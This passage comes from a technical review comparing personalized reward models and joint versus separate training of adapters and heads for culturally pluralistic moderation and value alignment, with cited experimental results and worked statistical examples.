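*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier method that doesn't require fitting anything for a new user. A small network converts two to eight comparisons the user has answered into a vector, which the reward model receives with each answer. In a test with two simulated users, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest one, accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for an ordinary reward model. With four kinds of users, it was 61%, compared with 53% for the ordinary model.

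The ordinary model could hardly have done well in that test, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a more recent method that also needs no extra training for a new user, but its network produces weights for a set of shared reward functions.

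### Results with real users

Simulated users disagree as much as the researcher wants them to. With real people, the benefit of personal weights has been small or absent.

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on two sets of real choices. One set, PRISM, contains conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries, and the other contains comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their own method, meta reward modelling, learns starting weights that should suit a new user after a single small adjustment. LoRe, an earlier method, learns each user's weights on a few shared reward functions. The table gives the accuracy for people who were not in the training data.

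| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| Variational preference learning | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| Meta reward modelling | 64.9 | 69.0 |

On PRISM, variational preference learning and LoRe did no better than one model for everyone, and the best method gained 0.7 points. The gains were larger on the Reddit summaries, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons. When Cai and colleagues built their method on features from a newer reward model, it reached 65.2 and 69.6, but most of the other methods used the older features.

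Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found even less benefit from fitting weights to each user. They wrote each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation, w_u = w̄ + δ_u, with a penalty on large deviations. Setting all the deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices from five countries. The deviations still didn't help when they removed the penalty or looked only at users with more than 200 comparisons.

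Personal deviations did not help new users either. With five comparisons per user, they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and with up to 50 they never beat the shared weights. The shared weights did raise accuracy by about three points over the original reward model, even for people who had not contributed any training data.

The same paper weakens some of the earlier evidence for personal weights. The LoRe team's released code stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

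Their method can detect personal preferences when they exist. With simulated users who often wanted opposite things, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for shared weights. The method also recovered an artificial disagreement that the researchers had added to the PRISM data.

Even so, the negative result may be due more to the features than to the people. Eldagla and colleagues took their features from a frozen reward model that had learned a single standard for everyone. In the experiment by Barreto and colleagues, this was the kind of feature for which personal weights gave no benefit. The planted disagreement doesn't rule this out, because the researchers added it directly to the features. To find out, someone would have to train φ on real choices with each user's identity attached and repeat the test with the deviations set to zero.

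Both studies also fitted weights to one person at a time. A platform could instead fit one set of weights to thousands of people in a country. This would remove most of the noise, but it would also average out their disagreements.

The table compares the methods by what a platform must store and what it can do with the result. "Text" means the method can shape written answers as well as labels.

| Method | Stored for each person or group | Can it serve someone new? | Text? |
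|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction head | A small layer, about 1,500 numbers with BERT-base | Only after training a new head | No |
| Annotator code or vector | One list of numbers | Only after learning the list from their labels | Not in these tests |
| Demographic profile | A few words | Yes, but with little gain in accuracy | Yes, with a language model |
| Written values | A short text | Yes, from their ratings or their own description | Yes, with a language model |
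| Country name in the prompt | A few words | Yes, if the model already knows the country's values | Yes |
| Language of the prompt | Nothing | Yes, but often with the wrong values | Yes |
| Reward weights | A short list of numbers, such as 32 | Yes, after about 10 to 50 comparisons; little or no gain so far with real people | Yes, by scoring answers |

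## The argument for a single global model

*Dealing with Disagreements* argues for one global model in only a few sentences. A fuller argument has five premises:

1. Most of what a judgment requires, above all understanding the text, is the same for every group.
2. Groups with few labels gain from the labels of other groups.
3. An extra head or adapter costs far less than an extra model.
4. One model is easier to update and audit than many.
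5. Predictions for all groups, side by side, show where the groups disagree.

Each premise is at least partly true, and each has a serious objection.

### Is understanding the text the same job everywhere?

A post might say "great job, genius" and end with an OK emoji. Readers in Ankara and Chicago both have to work out that "genius" is sarcastic before they can decide whether the post is offensive. Every group needs that step, so training a separate model to learn it for each country seems wasteful.

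In *CUMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often different demographic groups use the same parts of a model when the model can separate them. They added eight adapters to a frozen language model, and a router that picks two of them for each piece of text based on the text and the user's demographic profile. Different groups used the same adapters 76.4% of the time on school maths problems, but 18.2% of the time on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The lower figure is no more than random choices would produce.

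This supports sharing understanding across cultures while keeping value judgments separate. Moderation involves both, so its overlap would probably fall in between. All groups also shared the frozen model, which holds about 96% of the weights, so even a design meant to separate cultures relies mostly on shared weights.

The main objection is interference, which can happen at the output or in the encoder. Separate heads solve the problem only at the output.

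### Conflict at the output

Suppose a model has a single output for posts with the OK emoji. Its target is +1 when an annotator says "fine" and −1 when an annotator says "offensive", and 80% of the labels are "fine". With squared error, training looks for the output x that minimises

0.8(1 − x)² + 0.2(−1 − x)²

The minimum is at x = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The squared error is then 0.16 for the majority and 2.56 for the minority, 16 times as much. A larger encoder would not help, because 0.6 is already the best single answer. With a head for each group, one head can output +1 and the other −1, and both errors fall to zero.

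Sun and colleagues prove a more general version. If a model fits one bell curve to the answers of several groups, the best curve is centred on their weighted average, which may be a view hardly anyone holds. For example, if two equally large groups have centres six standard deviations apart, an answer halfway between them is about 2% as common as an answer at either centre.

They present this as a weakness of models that share all their weights, but the proof assumes that the output doesn't depend on who is asking. A shared model that receives the user's group as an input can give each group a different answer. In their experiments, the fully shared models also appear to have received demographic profiles, so the proof alone can't explain why those models scored lower than the routed adapters.

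### Distinctions the encoder has dropped

A head can't give two posts different labels if the encoder represents them identically. Suppose a small community uses one spelling of a word as a greeting and another as a slur. If the encoder gives a post with the first spelling and a post with the second the same list of numbers, h₁ = h₂, then Wh₁ + b = Wh₂ + b for every head. The community's head will therefore give both posts the same label, however many labeled examples it is trained on.

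An encoder with limited capacity may drop such a distinction, because keeping it barely lowers the total loss. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied this with a toy network that had to represent many features with a short list of numbers. Under some training settings, the network kept the most frequent features and ignored the rest, and its loss was roughly proportional to how often the ignored features occurred. Ignoring a feature found in one post in a thousand would then add almost nothing to the loss, even if every verdict that mattered to one community depended on that feature.

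Under other settings, the network kept all the features but let them overlap, so each slightly blurred the others. Doubling the length of the list halved this blurring. Liu and colleagues examined four families of large language models, and all four behaved this way. A large model is therefore more likely to blur a rare distinction than to lose it. A head can still learn to use a blurred distinction, but it will probably need more labels, which small groups lack.

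The amount of room matters in other toy experiments too. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, trained networks on pairs of tasks with one shared layer of varying size. When two easy tasks shared a single neuron, they reached average accuracies of 72% and 78%. Each reached 97% or 98% when paired with a harder task that the network barely learned, which suggests that the two easy tasks had been competing for the neuron. With two neurons, both easy tasks reached 100%. With seven or more, every pair of tasks reached 100% in all 100 runs.

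*Domain Expansion* (2026) warns that conflicting objectives can force a shared representation into a compromise that suits none of them. Its remedy, an alternative to a bigger encoder, is to give each objective its own direction in the representation, at right angles to the others.

A developer can test whether a group's problem lies in its head or in the encoder by freezing the encoder and training a new head on that group's labels. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) used this method in *Heads collapse, features stay* to study image classifiers that learned several tasks one after another. The classifiers often failed on old tasks even though a new head trained on the same features could still solve them. If a new head also fails, the features may be missing. This is harder to establish for a small group, because a new head can also fail when it has too few labels.

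### Evidence from multilingual models

Researchers have studied interference between languages much more than interference between value systems. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained a small encoder on each pair of 83 languages and compared these with encoders trained on one language. Adding a second language made the results worse in every case except when Croatian was added to Bosnian, which improved the Bosnian results slightly.

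The harm was often one-sided. Adding Welsh, for example, did little damage to other languages, but Welsh did badly when paired with them. Languages with fewer resources tended to lose more, which is evidence against the idea that small groups benefit most from sharing a model.

Larger encoders with 24 layers showed the same pattern. On a test of recognising what a user wants, an encoder trained only on Greek scored 45.8%. Adding one other language to the training data lowered the score to between 39.9% and 43.3%, and adding four lowered it to about 36%.

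Part of this drop may be due to less training on each language rather than to conflict. All the encoders within each experiment trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on several languages probably spent fewer steps on each. The initial experiment also used one million sentences for every language, so it didn't test whether a language with very little data gains from one with a lot.

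Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, controlled the amount of data and found much less interference. They trained models with three billion parameters on English and between 25 and 400 other languages, always with 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages had a larger share, the loss rose slightly, from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400.

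English made up 40% of the training data, so these figures are mainly evidence that sharing a model is safe for the largest group. Other languages also lost little performance as long as the amount of data for each stayed the same. Foroutan and colleagues blame the remaining losses on limited model capacity and low-quality data for rare languages, rather than on the number of languages.

The two studies are compatible if interference is mostly a problem for small models. An encoder the size of BERT-base would then be more prone to it than a current large language model. However, these experiments test how well models predict words or recognise requests, not moral judgments. The average loss over billions of words could also stay flat while a model loses a few distinctions that matter to a small community.

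### Do small groups gain from other groups' labels?

A simple example of partial pooling shows when borrowing helps. Suppose a platform wants to estimate how often a group labels a certain kind of post "offensive". It has n labels from the group and knows that the rate across all groups is 0.30. It combines the two rates:

estimate = w × group rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = n/(n + 25)

The number 25 is only for illustration. With ten labels, w is 0.29, so the estimate depends mostly on the overall rate. With 1,000 labels, w is 0.98, so it depends almost entirely on the group's own labels.

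If the group's true rate is p, the expected squared error from using only its own labels is p(1 − p)/n. This error comes from chance, because ten people rarely give exactly the group's true rate. Pooling reduces the effect of chance but pulls the estimate towards 0.30, so the expected squared error becomes

w² × p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)² × (p − 0.30)²

| True rate in the group | Labels | Error, own labels only | Error, pooled |
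|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 10 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| 0.35 | 1,000 | 0.00023 | 0.00022 |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 0.00024 | 0.00028 |

With ten labels, pooling removes most of the error for the group at 0.35 but doubles it for the group at 0.60. With 1,000 labels, pooling hardly changes the error.

The error for the group at 0.60 could change a decision. Most of its members find the post offensive, but the pooled estimate would average 0.39. Even if all ten annotators said "offensive", the estimate would reach only 0.50. A platform that removes posts when more than half of a group objects would never remove this one based on ten labels.

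With ten labels, pooling helps any group whose true rate is between about 0.15 and 0.51. A value of 25 is roughly the best choice if groups typically differ from the overall rate by nine percentage points. Pooling then improves the estimates on average but makes them worse for unusual groups. This is a drawback for the global model, because unusual groups most need a different answer from everyone else.

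One solution is to pool with similar groups instead of with everyone. If the group at 0.60 pooled with similar groups whose average rate was 0.55, its expected error with ten labels would fall to 0.003. But the platform would need to know which groups are similar, and ten labels are poor evidence of that.

In a comparable case, Foroutan and colleagues trained models on Slavic languages together with a large amount of English or Russian. English and Russian worked about equally well as long as they made up no more than half of the data. When the smaller languages had even less data of their own, Russian helped slightly more than English, and a mixture of the two worked best. Data from a similar group seems to matter most when a group has very little data of its own.

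### Where the pooling analogy breaks down

The formula is only an analogy for a neural network. Nobody sets w in a network, and groups that share an encoder share features rather than rates. Each group's head has its own constant, so it can learn that the group objects to 60% of posts while using features learned from all the groups. Sharing an encoder is more likely to harm a group by giving it features that don't suit it than by pulling its rate directly towards 0.30.

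Neural networks gain most from sharing when data is scarce. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula to the results of 774 training experiments on multilingual language models. According to this formula, a developer who wants to support four times as many languages without losing quality needs a model 1.4 times as large, but 32% less data for each language.

Longpre and colleagues also compared training a model for one language from scratch with continuing from a model already trained on many languages. Starting from the multilingual model gave better results at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. In the pooling formula, the two methods become almost equal as data grows, but here the multilingual start eventually became a disadvantage. Longpre and colleagues do not explain why.

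Those quantities apply to learning a whole language. A platform with a few thousand moderation labels from a country has far too little data to train a language model from scratch, so it should start from a shared model.

The gains from sharing aren't always mutual, though. Across all pairs of languages, Longpre and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much one language helped another and how much the other helped it in return. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but it gained less from other languages than they gained from it. Some languages with little data, such as Urdu and Pashto, showed interference with every partner. A platform should therefore compare a small group's accuracy with and without the other groups' data, because having few labels doesn't guarantee that the group will gain from sharing.

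### Are extra heads and adapters cheap?

The least controversial premise is that adapting a shared model to many value systems takes little extra computation or storage. Heads added almost nothing to the training time on Gab, while separate models took seven times as long. Adapters are bigger than heads but still small. A standard adapter in the experiments by Sun and colleagues had about 30 million weights, 0.37% as many as the language model. A hundred such adapters would add 37% to the storage one model needs, whereas a hundred full models would need a hundred times as much.

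However, this is only an argument against separate full models, since separately trained adapters are just as small. The saving is therefore a reason to share a base model, but not to train the adapters jointly.

Joint training doesn't necessarily save much computation either. In the fitted formula from Longpre and colleagues, training one model on four times as many languages takes about 3.8 times as much computation, compared with four times as much for four separate models that each cover a quarter of the languages. The larger saving comes after training, because the platform has to store and run only one model, 1.4 times as large as each separate model, instead of four models.

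Some ways of combining adapters also slow the model down. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the model with an ordinary adapter took 46 milliseconds to produce its first token and then wrote 44 tokens per second. With the smaller version of their routed adapters, it took 125 milliseconds and wrote 35 tokens per second. A platform that chooses one adapter per user in advance could avoid most of this delay.

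Annotators' labels are likely to cost more than model weights, and someone has to pay for the labels whether they are used to train a head, an adapter or a full model.

### Is one model easier to update and audit?

When a new insult or emoji becomes popular, a platform with one encoder can teach it the new meaning once. With a hundred full models, the platform would have to update each one and check that it hadn't missed any. One encoder also makes comparisons easier, because an auditor can run the same test posts through it and compare every head's predictions. The auditor can also compare the heads' weights directly, since all the heads use the same list of numbers. Weights from separately trained encoders don't correspond in this way.

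Changing the encoder changes it for everyone, so an update meant to improve the model's understanding of Brazilian slang could alter its verdicts in Indonesia. The platform therefore has to test every group after every update. With separate adapters on a frozen base, a faulty update to Brazil's adapter affects only Brazil.

Foroutan and colleagues saw such side effects when they introduced new languages partway through training. The loss on the earlier languages rose each time, then recovered as training continued on a mixture of old and new. A platform that updated its model with data from only one country would have no such mixture to help the model recover its performance for the other countries.

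In experiments by Lanzillotta and colleagues, mixing in a small sample of old examples was enough to preserve useful features in the encoder, but preventing errors at the output head took a much larger sample. Pre-trained models lost very little from their features. The gap between features and output was much smaller when each task had its own head. These results come from image classification, but they suggest that updating a pre-trained encoder with separate heads may be less risky than updating one with a single head.

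A platform could also freeze the encoder and update only the heads. Updating one group's head would then leave the others unchanged, but the heads couldn't learn any distinction the encoder doesn't already make. The platform would still have to update the encoder occasionally as language changes.

### Do side-by-side predictions reveal disagreement?

With a shared encoder, a platform processes each post once, then applies every head with very little extra computation. If the head for Turkey predicts "offensive" and the head for Argentina predicts "fine", moderators can see the conflict before the post causes trouble, which they couldn't do with a model that has a single output.

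Separate models allow the same comparison if they all process the post. On Gab, variance among the 18 separate models' predictions tracked human disagreement slightly better than variance among heads on a shared encoder. The comparison therefore requires less computation with a shared encoder but is not more accurate.

Sharing may hide some disagreements. If the encoder doesn't recognise a local slur, all the heads may predict "fine", and the platform will see agreement where people would disagree. Separate models are less likely to all make the same mistake. The heads in the study by Homayounirad and colleagues missed most of the real disputes.

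A platform could also misuse the comparison. *Dealing with Disagreements* warns that someone who wants better predictions of the majority label could find the heads that often dissent and give them less weight. Minority views might then count for even less than in an ordinary majority vote. The paper also suggests using only the best-performing heads when some annotators have few labels. To avoid the same harm, the platform would have to judge each head by how well it predicts its own annotator rather than by how often it agrees with the majority.

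### A shared encoder without central control

If all five premises hold, they make a good case for sharing the encoder, but not for giving the organisation that runs it control of the heads. Understanding text, learning from other groups' data and saving computation all depend mainly on the encoder. A platform could publish its encoder and let an organisation in Turkey collect labels, train a head and decide when to change it. The organisation would not have to hand over its labels.

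Auditing doesn't require central control either, as long as the auditor can run every head. Updates are harder, because a head trained on the old encoder may not work properly with the new one. The platform would have to keep the old encoder available until local organisations had retrained and tested their heads.

Whoever trains the encoder would still have some power over every head, because the training data influences which distinctions the encoder keeps. If the encoder didn't distinguish a greeting from a slur, an organisation in Turkey couldn't correct this by retraining its head. It would need an adapter that changes the encoder's output, or a say in the next encoder's training data.

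## Joint and separate training compared in experiments

On the Gab data, a separate model for each annotator did worse than one shared encoder with many heads. Several teams have since run the same kind of comparison for cultures and languages. Some found joint training better and others separate training, but many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same design.

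### A whole model for each language

The most complete separation is to train a separate language model on each language. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, compared XLM-R, a model trained on many languages at once, with five models trained mainly on one language each. They put verbs into questions of the form "Should I do this?" and found the direction along which each model's numerical representations of these questions varied most. A verb's position along that direction was its score, from bad to good. The table gives the correlation between these scores and human ratings.

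| | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multilingual model | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Separate models | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The multilingual model and the separate models both averaged 0.81. Czech lost the most from sharing, but XLM-R's training data had 4.4 gigabytes of Czech text and the separate Czech model's had 80, so the amount of text may matter more than the sharing. English may also have influenced the German and Chinese scores in the multilingual model, where they correlated more closely with the English scores (0.95 and 0.94) than they did between the separate models (0.89 and 0.91).

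The test could not measure whether a model knew local norms, because it used the same human ratings for all five languages, and none of those ratings were collected specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. These models are also very small by current standards.

### Adapters as a middle option

Nearly all the later comparisons use adapters. Inside a language model, each layer multiplies a list of numbers h by large matrices of weights. The usual kind of adapter, called LoRA, leaves such a matrix W₀ frozen and adds a small trainable correction:

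h′ = W₀h + BAh

The matrix A compresses h into a much shorter list, and B expands the result back to full length. If h has 4,096 numbers and the short list has 64, A and B together have about 524,000 weights, or 3% of the 16.8 million in W₀.

Joint training fits one adapter, a pair of matrices, to data from every culture, and the prompt usually names the culture. Separate training gives each culture its own adapter, and the platform switches between them. A third design mixes a few adapters from a pool for each user.

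All three designs keep the pretrained weights W₀, so the experiments test only whether cultures should share the last, small step of training. They don't test what happens when every country builds its own model. Because the cultures still share W₀, a separate adapter for each culture is closer to the 2021 proposal's heads than to a separate model for each culture, although an adapter, unlike a head, can change how the model processes a text.

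### Survey answers as training data for moderation

Three teams trained models on answers to the World Values Survey, tested them mostly on moderation tasks such as detecting hate speech, and got three different results.

The first comparison was in *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024). The researchers chose 50 survey questions and the average answers for nine cultures defined by language, using answers from Mexico and Argentina, for example, to represent Spanish. They had GPT-4 reword the questions to produce about 500 more examples per culture, with the answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 once for each culture and once on all the data together, with a sentence in the prompt naming the culture.

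On 59 public datasets, the separate models raised the average score by 8.1% over GPT-3.5, and the joint model by just over 4%. Li and colleagues suspect that data from different cultures got mixed up in the joint model.

Repetition could also explain the gap. The joint model trained on nine times as many examples as each separate model, all reworded from the same 50 questions. In another experiment, the researchers found that scores fell once a culture had more than 500 generated examples, which they attributed to overfitting. Some of the improvement over GPT-3.5 may be unrelated to values, because GPT-3.5 often declined to give a clear verdict and the fine-tuned models usually gave one.

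Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, applied the same method to Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and added Greek as a tenth culture. They used adapters and tested both the base model, which only continues text, and the version trained to follow instructions. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Llama 3.1 8B | No cultural training | Separate adapters | Joint adapter |
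|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 23.77 | 27.21 | 27.39 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 30.00 | 27.98 | 34.57 |

With the instruction-tuned version, the joint adapter did better than the separate adapters in every culture except Greek, nine of the ten, and the separate adapters did worse than no training. With the base version, each design did better in five cultures, but the margins varied widely. Joint training raised the Arabic F1 from 17 to 33 and lowered the Greek F1 from 36 to 15. Changes this large are hard to attribute to moral values, and the researchers used only one random seed.

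Part of the difference probably comes from learning to answer in the right format. Before training, 21% of the instruction-tuned model's answers were unusable, for example because they ignored the question. The separate adapters cut this to 11%. If the joint adapter also made six passes over its data, it had about ten times as much practice in giving short, correctly formatted answers, which could raise its F1 without teaching it anything about any culture.

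The researchers also tested every separate adapter on every culture's texts. If the adapters had learned values, each should have done best on its own culture's texts, but only the Chinese and Spanish adapters did. The Spanish adapter got the highest F1 in eight of the ten cultures, including Bengali, German and Turkish. The Arabic adapter reached only 42% of the best adapter's F1 on Arabic texts.

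Adilazuarda and colleagues summarise this with a distinctiveness score, which divides each adapter's F1 on its own culture by the best adapter's F1 there and averages the results over the cultures. The score was 0.76 with survey data and rose to 0.89 when they added short stories about everyday norms, such as whether a guest should ask how long to stay. Ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1.0, so the rise in F1 is better evidence that the stories helped. F1 rose by about 11 points, more than the difference between joint and separate training on survey data.

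Zhang and colleagues made the most careful of the three comparisons, running each design five times. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and tested two tasks for each of five cultures. "Plain" means the original survey answers, and "reworded" means Li and colleagues' larger set.

| F1, average of two tasks | Separate, plain | Joint, plain | Separate, reworded | Joint, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
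| Arabic | 42.95 | 37.59 | 49.73 | 56.64 |
| Bengali | 49.16 | 48.32 | 46.30 | 49.33 |
| Chinese | 23.04 | 23.62 | 31.78 | 36.44 |
| Spanish | 49.79 | 45.44 | 53.39 | 50.62 |
| Turkish | 52.61 | 44.48 | 58.52 | 57.88 |

Separate training scored higher in four of the five cultures with plain data, and joint training scored higher in three of the five with reworded data. But the joint results with reworded data varied widely between runs. On Arabic hate speech, the joint adapter averaged 44 across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 14, and the separate adapter averaged 36, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The standard error of the 8.6-point difference is about 6.5 points, so the joint adapter's lead could easily be due to chance.

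If only differences larger than three standard errors count, separate training did better on three of the ten tasks with plain data, and joint training did better on none. With reworded data, separate training did better on three and joint training on one. The individual tasks therefore favour separate training more than the averages do.

These results are less informative about values, though. Two of the three clear wins for separate training with reworded data were on spam detection in Chinese and Turkish, and whether a message is spam depends little on moral priorities. Joint training had one clear win, scoring 48 against 41 on threat detection in Bengali. If the scores average F1 over both classes, as the scores in Li and colleagues' work did, a model that always answered "no" would also get 48.

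### Separate adapters with a router

Zhang and colleagues think that survey answers are the wrong training data for moderation. Knowing how important family is to people in Turkey tells a model little about which Turkish comments are abusive. Their own method, CultureManager, creates training examples for each task and culture:

1. GPT-4o writes web searches from the name of the culture, the name of the task and a few unlabelled test-style examples. One such search was for Spanish expressions of negative stance on social media.
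2. A search agent retrieves web pages and summarises them.
3. GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the format of the task, about 1,000 per culture.
4. Each culture's examples train one adapter on a frozen model.
5. When a new text arrives, the culture router switches on the matching adapter.

CultureManager had the highest average in four of the five cultures and was a close second for Spanish. Across all five, it averaged 54.9, compared with 50.2 for the joint adapter trained on reworded survey data and 47.9 for the separate adapters trained on the same data.

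This doesn't show that separation helps, because CultureManager's training data were different too. The team ran a better test by training a single adapter on all of CultureManager's data. That adapter did worse than the separate ones, by a larger margin than with survey data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of task formats. The single adapter had to learn ten tasks as well as five cultures, so some of the interference may have come from mixing different tasks, such as spam detection and stereotype detection, rather than different cultures' values.

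The router chose the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks, and less often on spam. But the five cultures' moderation datasets were each in a different language, so the router mostly had to recognise the language. Distinguishing posts from Mexico and Spain, or identifying that an English post comes from Turkey, would be much harder.

Routing errors can cancel the benefit of separate adapters. Suppose the right adapter scores 60, a wrong one scores 40, and a joint model that needs no router scores 55. If the router picks the right adapter with probability r, the separate system scores 40 + 20r on average, so it beats the joint model only if r is above 0.75. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of survey-trained adapters, the separate adapters had no routing errors because the researchers told the system which culture each test belonged to.

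CultureManager's advantage also depended on the base model. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 67.6 for Arabic, barely above the 67.2 that the model without cultural training reached with a prompt about cultural perspectives. Adapters trained on Arabic survey answers scored about 63, below the 65.1 of the model with no cultural training or prompt. For Bengali, CultureManager raised the score from 33.0 to 50.7. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for joint adapters on the 70B model, so it is still unknown whether joint training catches up in larger models.

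### Value questions instead of moderation

Two other comparisons tested models on questions about values, and joint training came out ahead in both.

*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) aligns Llama 3 8B with the cultures of 18 countries. Its method, CultureSPA, uses no new data from people in those countries. The model writes about 13,000 questions modelled on the World Values Survey, then answers each one twice, once with no country specified and once as a person from a given country. The researchers keep the questions on which the two answers differ, because they expect these to reveal the model's knowledge of the country. They use the resulting 62,127 examples to train either one joint adapter or a separate adapter for each country.

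To score a model, Xu and colleagues take the most common human answer in each country to each of 260 survey questions and compare it with the model's answer:

score = 100 × (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of answers. The model scored 66.22 when the prompt only named the country it should represent.

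| Share of the training data | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 66.19 | 65.75 | 66.23 | 66.44 | 66.75 |
| Joint | 65.52 | 66.47 | 66.56 | 66.63 | 67.29 |

Joint training outperformed separate training at every size except the smallest. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on many cultures together helps the model learn how they relate.

The differences are small, however. With all the data, joint training scored 0.54 points higher than separate training, which put its answers only 1.6% closer to the survey. The separate adapters' score also fell by 0.44 points when their data doubled from 20% to 40%. More data should not normally lower a score, and if chance can move it by that much, a lead of 0.54 points is weak evidence that joint training is better. Without any training, the model scored 67.50 when the prompt asked it to think about how the country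 relates to other cultures, which is higher than the joint adapter scored with the ordinary prompt.

The results are also the reverse of what partial pooling would predict. Borrowing from other groups should help most when each group has little data, but joint training did worse than separate training with about 700 examples per country and better with about 3,500. One possible reason is that the model itself generated the training answers. More examples could then make it apply what it had already learned about each country more consistently, but they added no new information that could help a poorly represented country.

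*PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* used human judgments. Its training data included 790 questions from China, 366 from Indonesia and 203 from Sri Lanka, each in a local language. It trained one adapter on all the data and a separate adapter for each country, all on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Country | Training questions | Separate accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 790 | 78.8% | 78.5% |
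| Indonesia | 366 | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| Sri Lanka | 203 | 83.4% | 89.0% |

The country with the least data gained the most from joint training, and the one with the most data gained nothing, as partial pooling predicts.

The comparison is not quite even, however, because the joint adapter was also trained on 85 extra questions adapted from a Sinhala knowledge test. Without them, its accuracy for Sri Lanka was 87.3%, so the extra data accounts for about 1.7 points of the 5.6-point gain. The Indonesian gain could also come from a difference in training data. Training on each question with its answer options in several orders raised accuracy from 68.9% to 71.5%. If the separate Indonesian adapter lacked this step, joint training may have contributed almost nothing there.

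For Indonesia, the team also tried two ways of handling disagreement among the five people who had answered each question. Training on only the majority answer gave an accuracy of 65.1%, and training on all five answers gave 68.9%. That 3.8-point gain is larger than the 2.6-point average gap between the joint and separate adapters.

### Routing on the text and the user

Sun and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both designs. Their system of eight routed adapters, CuMA, trains the whole pool jointly but lets different users activate different adapters. It first turns a profile into a sentence, such as a description of a 55-year-old Buddhist living in Thailand, and a frozen language model converts the sentence into a list of numbers e. A router combines this list with h, the model's current description of the text, and gives each adapter a score:

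s = Wᵣ[h, e]

A softmax turns the two highest scores into weights gᵢ that add up to 1, the other adapters stay off, and the layer's output becomes

h′ = W₀h + Σ gᵢBᵢAᵢh

If the two best scores are 2 and 1, for example, the first adapter gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The router learns which users to group together, without anyone assigning adapters to countries. Training penalizes it for sending everyone to the same few adapters. If two users activate different adapters, their data train separate adapters but the same router.

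In the main test, WorldValuesBench, the model predicts how a person with a given profile answered a question in the World Values Survey. The table gives accuracy with Qwen3-8B as the base model. For the last column, Sun and colleagues removed some profiles from the training data and tested the models only on those profiles.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on unseen profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt, no training | 34.92 | – |
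| One ordinary adapter | 40.06 | 32.40 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.54 | – |
| Adapter pool routed by text (HydraLoRA) | 45.36 | 36.24 |
| CuMA | 50.64 | 48.10 |

The unseen profiles were new combinations of traits from countries already in the training data. For example, the data might lack 55-year-old Buddhists in Thailand but include other people there. The result shows that CuMA can combine what it learned about age, religion and country, but not that it would work for a country missing from its data.

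Extra capacity doesn't explain CuMA's lead over a single adapter. A smaller version, whose eight adapters together had as many weights as the single adapter, not counting the router, still scored 49.02.

But the ordinary adapter may have been a weak baseline. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 34.30, below the 37.06 that the same model reached with a profile in the prompt and no training. Sun and colleagues report learning rates 5 to 40 times lower than those used for adapters in the PlurVA entry and in the work of Adilazuarda and colleagues. If the ordinary adapter was trained at these rates, it may not have learned enough.

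Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge written answers from each system. CuMA's answers beat those of the untrained model about 77% of the time on PRISM, compared with 65% for full fine-tuning. GPT-4o had also supplied the training rewards for that comparison, so the systems had partly learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly. Five researchers checked 100 examples and got similar results, with CuMA ahead of the other adapter methods.

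The experiment is evidence about how best to build a joint model, but it can't show that a joint model beats separate ones, because none of the baselines was a separate model or adapter for each culture.

### What the mean-collapse theorem proves

Sun and colleagues blame the weaker results of fully shared models on "mean collapse", their name for the averaging in the bell-curve theorem. The theorem depends on two assumptions that don't hold for the models in the experiment.

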